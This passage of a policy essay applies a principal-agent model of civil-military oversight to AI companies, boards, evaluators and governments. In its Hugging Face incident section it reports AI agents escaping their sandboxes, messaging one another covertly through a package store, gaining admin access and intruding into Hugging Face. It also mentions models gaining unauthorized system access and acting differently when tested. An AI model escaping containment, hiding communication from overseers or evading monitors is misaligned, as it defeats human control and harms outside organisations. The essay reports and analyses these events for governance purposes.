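In *The Pentagon Purge Is Making America Weaker*, McGrath (2026) argues that the remaining officers learn from the firings to keep unwelcome advice to themselves. McGrath is a former Marine officer who has run for Congress as a Democrat. She offers historical comparisons but no evidence of how advice has changed. The model gives her argument some support.

Suppose a planner thinks an operation has a one-in-four chance of going badly wrong, and his job is worth 40 points to him. If he believes that giving a warning carries a 0.3 chance of losing his job, his expected loss from speaking is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. If he keeps quiet, he loses his job only if the operation fails and somebody discovers that he had doubts. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, his expected loss from silence is 0.25 × 0.2 × 40 = 2 points. He will speak only if his sense of duty is worth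 more than 10 points to him. If he stays silent, civilians will probably never notice, because there will be no record of his doubts.

Fear of dismissal would also discourage padded estimates, which civilians would welcome. But because padded and honest estimates look alike, the same fear would deter some honest warnings.

Selecting for agreement has a more ambiguous effect. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that advisers reveal more of their private information to a decision maker when the two want similar things. A general who shares the president's goals has less reason to exaggerate, and the president has more reason to believe his bad news. This benefit is much weaker if the general got the job by agreeing about facts rather than goals, such as whether a war is going well, or if he thinks he will lose it by contradicting the president about them.

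The removal of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, raises this concern. He lost his post in August 2025, two months after a preliminary assessment by his agency leaked. It suggested that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only months, while Trump insisted that they had destroyed it. Officials did not publicly link Kruse's removal to the assessment, but an analyst could easily do so.

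Feaver's recent comments put more weight on trust than his 1990s model did. In his 2025 essay, he urged scholars to work on strengthening the norms that build trust between civilians and officers. In an episode of the podcast Chalkboard Politics, he discussed when officers should "speak up but not out," meaning be candid in private without taking a dispute to the public. The episode also covered how highly publicized firings, resignations and leaks can damage the legitimacy of institutions, and he warned against treating constitutional guardrails as indestructible. The norm of speaking up privately depends on officers trusting that they can do it safely. If they lose that trust, some will stay silent and others may decide that it is safer to object through anonymous leaks, which would increase the shirking that civilians meant to punish.

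Congress may soon provide some evidence. Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, so officers will again answer to divided principals from January 2027. Committees will be able to ask dismissed generals under oath what they had advised and what happened next. Their answers would help to distinguish selection from punishment, although dismissed generals have an interest in remembering their advice as candid.

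## Boards and outside evaluators overseeing AI executives

The board of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces a problem similar to the one presidents face in overseeing generals. The board is the principal, and the chief executive and staff are its agents. Directors usually meet only a few times a year and know far less about a new model than the people training it. Whether executives do what the board wants should therefore depend on how far their goals differ from the board's, how likely the board is to notice if they pursue their own goals, and how likely it is to punish them.

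Other writers on AI use the word "agent" for the software. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the AI system as the agent and the person instructing it as the principal, and doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control systems that make rapid, uninterpretable decisions. This doubt applies much less to executives, who care about money, reputation and keeping their jobs. A company can also have both problems at once, if its model disobeys the engineers and its executives hide this from the board.

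*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of principal-agent relationships in which society relies on governments, governments on AI companies, and boards on executives. It uses general principal-agent theory, not Feaver's model. Nobody appears to have published work applying his model to AI developers, so the comparison here is an inference and fits some parts of the problem better than others.

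Feaver's argument that civilians have a right to be wrong applies poorly to company boards. He gives civilians that right because voters choose them. The public does not elect a company's directors, though it would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. An executive who faithfully carries out a board's reckless instruction is "working" in Feaver's sense, but this does not serve democracy. A board's control over its executives protects the public only if the board wants roughly what the public would want.

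### How the two boards are set up

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give control of the board to people who do not profit from the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI says the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, initially held about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the company despite holding a minority of the shares, because it appoints all of the directors and can replace them at any time.

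The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's when the new structure took effect. Most of the other directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on both, so the Foundation's board was likely to miss whatever the company's board missed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the directors. They receive advance notice of some major decisions but do not run the company. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The Trust oversees the company mainly through what Feaver calls selection,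 in this case by choosing directors.

Selection can narrow the preference gap, but directors also have to keep the company solvent. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. Agreements of that size give executives a strong reason to release models on schedule and put similar pressure on the board. The widest preference gap may therefore be between the company as a whole and the public.

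### The board that fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chairman and resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and to any staff who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Within five days, Altman was set to return and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

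A law firm that reviewed Altman's removal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion, though his conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman rejoined the board that month.

OpenAI's directors had almost no support when they fired Altman, and nearly the whole company refused to work under a replacement. Truman, by contrast, had the backing of the Joint Chiefs when he dismissed MacArthur, and no unit refused to serve under Ridgway, MacArthur's successor. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said they gave almost no warning because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. The secrecy also kept them from winning over the staff and Microsoft beforehand. Any board that distrusts its chief executive this much will have the same difficulty, because the people whose support it needs are likely to tell the executive.

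Unlike soldiers, who have no other government to work for, OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft together and continue much the same work. They also had money at stake, since the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Feaver's theory requires agents to accept their principal's right to punish, but most of OpenAI's staff did not accept the board's right to do so during those five days.

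The restructuring confirmed the Foundation's legal authority over the company, but the board already had legal authority when it fired Altman in 2023. Employees now have more to lose from a crisis, since investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion by October 2025. Truman's dismissal of MacArthur may have taught officers to expect punishment, but Altman's return probably taught AI executives not to expect it. Smaller penalties may be the best ones the directors have left. A committee that delays a model deprives executives of something valuable without asking anyone to work for a new boss, so it is much less likely to provoke a revolt.

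### What a board can learn without its managers

Toner also said that the old board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who depend on executives for information can ask for more, but this does not help when the executives themselves do not understand what is happening. OpenAI had this problem in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in training and testing escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. Without human direction, they left one another messages in a shared store of software packages, used that store to reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

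| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the software store |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the store, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the store, and agents set up a new message board |
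| July 10–12 | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion |

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, although a team in their company had seen some of it more than a month earlier. They rebuilt the store, which accidentally wiped the board, and the evaluations resumed. The UN's scientific panel on AI, in the brief that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize, also found that engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI concedes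 that, in hindsight, it should have responded earlier to some of them.

OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone hid the May sightings, so this does not look like shirking. It is closer to Tullock's hierarchy, in which a leader's wishes get lost on the way down, except that here a warning got lost on the way up. The warning did not reach the company's incident leaders in five weeks, so it had little chance of reaching its directors.

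Experts disagree about which agency problem the incident exposed. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson is that cybersecurity was neglected, but considers it more serious that current training can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in the models.

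Both can be true, but the objection is more useful to a board because directors can ask where the company's monitoring stops, even though they cannot retrain a model. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor could have found this gap by asking for a list of evaluations and the monitors on each, without understanding any of the messages between agents. Police patrols are good at finding this kind of gap, as long as someone thinks to request such a list.

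Alarms from outside also helped. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, after OpenAI's disclosure Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Because Anthropic's management had not looked for such cases earlier, it could hardly have told the directors about them.

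OpenAI allowed a limited outside investigation, in which two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, while METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates as June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes May, so the investigation did not cover why the first warning led to no action, which is the question a board would most want answered. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

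OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These alerts go to researchers and security engineers, so the board would need another rule on when to tell directors about them.

### Evaluators inside the building

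Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a model shortly before its release. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). It could use the finished model and read its raw reasoning, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR's report is dated June 26, the day agents inside OpenAI gained administrator access to the software store. A different model, which OpenAI never meant to release, was mainly responsible.

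Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing only finished models could not have caught the incident. Apollo tests models for deception and wants to become an embedded evaluator, an outside tester with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. It therefore stands to gain from this argument, but the dates support it.

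In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised evaluators permanent access of this kind. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12. On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team has company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

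OpenAI acted later and has apparently given evaluators less access. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting a different commitment under a White House accord with AI companies and did not mention Altman's promise.

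Embedded evaluators are a form of intrusive monitoring and should make detection more likely because they can see work in progress. But the executives' side arranged this monitoring, not the board, a little as if generals had hired their own inspectors. A company that can require redactions has some control over what its principal learns. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. As a partial remedy, METR and Redwood attached a statement to their July investigation saying that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Directors could also read the unredacted version.

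Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposals for regulation also suggest a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one. Companies currently choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator that wants to be invited back a reason to please the company.

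Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The last condition concerns punishment more than detection. An evaluator can tell a board that a model is dangerous, but executives will change their plans only if they expect the board to act on the warning.

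### Three dismissals

Six evaluators in a large company also need its staff to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and dates the dismissals to the previous week. The company said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the violations.

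The researchers disagree. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

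The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and it will give outsiders less access if it cannot trust its own staff with those secrets. Punishing a real breach could therefore protect evaluators' access. But colleagues who cannot see the evidence know only that the company dismissed a man whose job included talking to METR, apparently over how he did it. Unless OpenAI tells them exactly what they may share, the safe choice is to tell evaluators less and withhold even some permitted information.

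In the border-guard example, suppose frightened staff stopped helping the inspectors and the probability of detection fell from 0.7 to 0.4. The expected punishment would then be 0.4 × 0.6 × 40 = 9.6, just below the 10 points the army gains by shirking, so the army would shirk even though the inspectors were the same.

An employee's disclosure can also be shirking toward one principal and a fire alarm for another. If a researcher reveals something the chief executive told staff to keep confidential, the executive will see it as disobedience, but the board may have badly needed the information. A board that values these alarms should not let executives alone decide whether to dismiss the people who raise them. It could require a committee of directors to examine the evidence before the company fires anyone who works on safety or deals with evaluators. Legal protection for whistleblowers would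 help when the directors side with management.

### Training that OpenAI paused

OpenAI has also paused work it presumably wanted to continue. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It was running smaller experiments first to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. OpenAI says this work has meant significant cost and delays to its research.

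Pausing training costs money and gives rivals time, so it is better evidence of working than a published promise to be careful. As with the border-guard mission, however, obedience alone does not show whether the executives wanted to shirk. They may have shared the board's concern about safety or expected the Safety and Security Committee to block a later release. They may also have seen that another scandal so soon after July would be bad for business, in which case their interests happened to match the board's.

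OpenAI would face a harder test if one of its models narrowly failed its standards just after a rival had released a better model. If the company then lowered the standard and released its own model, the public might never find out, so the known cases probably make OpenAI look more careful than it is. Embedded evaluators could help by checking what evidence OpenAI requires before it restarts the paused training.

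### A supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues think evaluators are not enough because they can warn but cannot stop anything. Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model for its evaluators, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

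Their first proposal is to name an owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision, and it would add the outcome later. A public summary would name the owner, but the objectors' names would stay confidential. If something went wrong, reviewers would judge the decision by what the owner knew at the time rather than by the result.

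In Feaver's model, such a record would mainly make blame more accurate. The army in the example shirked once inspectors began blaming it for bad luck, and a good record would show whether a manager ignored a warning or never received it. It would help less with detection, since a record of the decision to resume OpenAI's evaluations in July would probably have named somebody who knew nothing of the May sightings. Named owners may also become too cautious, like the officers Avant described, a risk Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge.

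Their second proposal is to place an outside supervisor inside each company, with the same access as an employee and funded by a pool that all the companies pay into. The supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox. Concerns would go first to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The person able to order a stop would not report to the chief executive.

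The main attraction of a power to stop work is that using it is much milder than dismissing someone. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and could not sustain the decision, whereas a supervisor could halt one training run and leave everybody in their jobs. But the power to stop work does not by itself deter executives from attempting something forbidden. Suppose they would gain 10 points from a forbidden release, the supervisor would catch 70 percent of attempts, and the only consequence of being caught would be that the release was blocked. They would still gain 3 points on average by trying, so the board would need to add its own penalty.

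The supervisor would also be an agent, with its own reasons to err. Because it would get heavy blame for a harmful model but little credit for a useful one, it might stop too much. It might also hesitate when a stop would be very expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years but never fully used its strong powers. In Feaver's terms, the probability of detection was high but the probability of punishment was low.

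A contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and a company could withdraw if a stop threatened years of its work. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that durable supervision will need a law. They also suggest that the power to stop training and releases should take effect only once enough companies have signed, so that the first to sign does not fall behind. Their evidence is a list of fifty older mechanisms, such as referees, quarantine and aircraft flight recorders. The list shows that societies have often found such checks useful, but not that this one would work on an AI developer. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.

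The only immediate step they ask for is that a company publicly name the people who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, and those who can overrule them. OpenAI has to decide part of this anyway for its new incident rules, so it could publish that part with little extra work.

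## Governments overseeing AI developers

Soldiers are the state's agents in a way that AI companies are not. An officer swears an oath, lives under military law and fights with equipment the state owns. A frontier AI developer owns its models and raises its own money, and no government delegated the work to it. It ordinarily relates to the state as a regulated business, like an airline. It is the state's agent only for work it does under a government contract.

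This difference narrows what can count as shirking. An officer shirks whenever he puts his own preferences ahead of the civilians', even if he breaks no rule, but a company is free to follow its own preferences within the law. The nearest equivalent for a regulated developer is breaking the law, or complying on paper while defeating the law's purpose. The civilians' right to be wrong is also narrower. A president may send an army into a foolish war but needs legal authority to give a company any order. The company can also lobby against a rule or sue over it without being disloyal.

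Other parts of the model still apply. The inequality from the border-guard example applies to any actor that compares its gain from breaking a rule with the punishment it expects, and Becker applied similar reasoning to criminals. Feaver's condition that agents accept punishment also seems to hold, although courts secure much of the compliance that professional ethics secures among officers. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company disputed the apparent reason for the order, but switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

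Selection survives only in part. A government can choose whose models to buy, but it does not choose who builds them.

### What governments can see

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

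The EU AI Act gives regulators more power to inspect AI models directly. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to provide safety reports on their most capable models and to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in July 2025.

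| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Patrol or alarm |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Patrol on paper (frameworks and risk summaries); alarm (incident reports and whistleblowers) |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | The same mixture |
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | Patrol (document requests and evaluations); alarm (warnings from a scientific panel and complaints from businesses that build on the models) |
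| EU code of practice | In use, for companies that signed | Patrol (safety reports); alarm (incident reports) |
| US and UK government testing | In use, by agreement | Patrol, where the developer lets the testers in |

An incident report is an unusual fire alarm because the company has to report itself. The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had announced it, so no reporting deadline would have brought the news sooner. It is unclear whether California's law covered the break-in. The law's definition of an incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt, so only the second could apply, and whether it does is open to dispute.

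Whistleblowers can report what management has missed or hidden. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it might be little help to a researcher in the position Korbak describes, accused of telling METR too much.

Government testers come closest to a real patrol, but they need developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute test models under agreements with developers. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK institute and private testers before releasing Fable 5, and that they and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A developer that stopped cooperating would break no US or UK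 law. Tests also reveal less when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

### Fines and the gain from an early release

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or up to €15 million if that is more.

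Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion and the probabilities of detection and punishment are both 0.5. The expected penalty is then a quarter of the fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $750,000 |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | $225 million |

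The developer is considering skipping some tests it has promised and releasing a model a month early. If this raised its revenue for that month by 10 percent, it would take in an extra $250 million. If half of that were profit, it would gain $125 million. The EU's fine would deter it, but California would need to charge it with about 500 separate violations to offset the gain.

The EU's advantage depends on companies believing that it will use its power. If the probability of detection is still 0.5, the developer would release early if it thought the probability of punishment was below about 0.28. The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August, so the companies have little experience of how it uses that power. The fines assumed here are also maximums, and regulators usually impose less.

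Fast growth weakens the EU's fine further, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. Legis1 reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales up recent revenue to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May. A developer that took in $14 billion last year and now earns at a rate of $47 billion a year would face a maximum fine of $420 million, so it would expect to lose $105 million. The same 10 percent gain for a month would bring it about $196 million in profit, so it would release early.

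Developers that are caught risk more than fines. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which might cost the company far more than a fine of 3 percent of turnover. California has no such power, and SB 53 relies more on public exposure. A company that breaks a published promise may lose customers or face lawsuits worth many times the fine. Those losses could be enough to deter a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but they are hard to predict, and an executive in a hurry will probably underestimate them.

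### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic came closest to being a military agent when it worked for the Pentagon. In late 2024, it became the first major AI lab to strike a deal to work on classified US military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, a critical article in a partisan magazine, quotes the memo as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Other developers faced the same demand. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*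 (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's three rivals for this work had accepted the standard at every level of classification, and a source identified that company as Elon Musk's xAI.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account of the next steps from the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept, but Amodei refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

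President Trump told all federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to bar its contractors and suppliers from working with the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no US company had received the supply-chain label before. It also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were still helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

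The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support. It also feared that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. In court, it argued that the government was retaliating against it for its public views on AI safety.

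Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have so far split over them. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, quotes a CNN report that she also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment, because the government had not given Anthropic due process before acting.

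On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. She read the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and thought its history concerned hostile states, which have little in common with a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

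Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

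### Shirking or a refusal of terms

On the public record, this looks mostly like a refusal of terms. Amodei said that the two disputed uses had never been in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts. If so, the company was declining new work. A military officer who announced which lawful wars he was willing to fight would be shirking, whereas a supplier that set similar limits on the use of its products would usually just lose the sale.

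The Pentagon has a stronger argument than this comparison suggests, because a model can change after delivery. A rifle maker cannot lock its rifles remotely during a battle, but an AI developer might be able to update, restrict or withdraw its software, and officers in the field might not know until it failed. That would be moral hazard in the ordinary sense. Feaver's argument for letting elected civilians decide also applies here.

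But the danger Katsas described was something Anthropic might do later, and a principal who expects an agent to shirk can normally choose another agent. Replacing Claude would be selection, or the withdrawal of delegated authority. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order left the Pentagon free to replace it. The order blocked the use of other powers to punish the company for refusing. A contractor that uses Claude to write its payroll software poses no obvious risk to a military operation, so telling it to drop Anthropic is hard to explain except as a penalty.

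The government later adopted a narrower remedy. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This limits suppliers' opportunity to shirk without restricting their other business.

It is also unclear which principal Anthropic would have been defying. MeriTalk lists bills in Congress that would write similar limits into law. One, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance and ban lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization. If Congress passed it, a supplier with Anthropic's terms would be asking for little more than the law required. Until then, the president's reading of "lawful" prevails, and a company with stricter terms can rely only on its contract.

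Other developers will consider Anthropic's case when deciding whether to refuse government demands. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for turning down the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI made its own deal soon after the February deadline and said it had secured limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations notes that if the government breaks those terms, OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract. A company that had watched what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to do that.

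The punishment hurt Anthropic less than a similar one would hurt an officer, who has only one possible employer. The company told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, yet its run-rate revenue more than tripled in the months around the designation. A developer with many private customers can withstand losing even a very large government customer.

### Export controls and subpoenas

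The June order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a second punishment, or perhaps a precaution. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed showed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), so outsiders could not check either account. An official said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

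The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Eighteen days is quick for a government, but a company cannot easily learn from a penalty if it has to guess the reason for it. Anthropic had let the government test the model before release. If developers come to think that cooperation does not protect them, or even supplies evidence against them, they have less reason to invite government testing.

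The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used a slower method, investigating by subpoena. It confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

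A subpoena is a form of police-patrol monitoring that a company cannot decline, so it should raise the probability of detection more than voluntary testing does. But the agency is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, it compares what a company did with what the company told its customers, so a developer can reduce the risk of such a case by promising less. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and fines the company if it breaks the order. Those fines can be very large, as when Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over violations of a 2012 privacy order.

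### How likely punishment seems from inside a company

On November 19, 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. This opposition may lower a developer's estimate of q, the probability of punishment. If no federal safety rules exist, federal officials can hardly punish a company for breaking them. State officials might punish companies under state laws, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a state that expects a long legal fight may bring fewer cases. European officials have to consider trade retaliation. Trump threatened tariffs when the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in an advertising case in September 2025.

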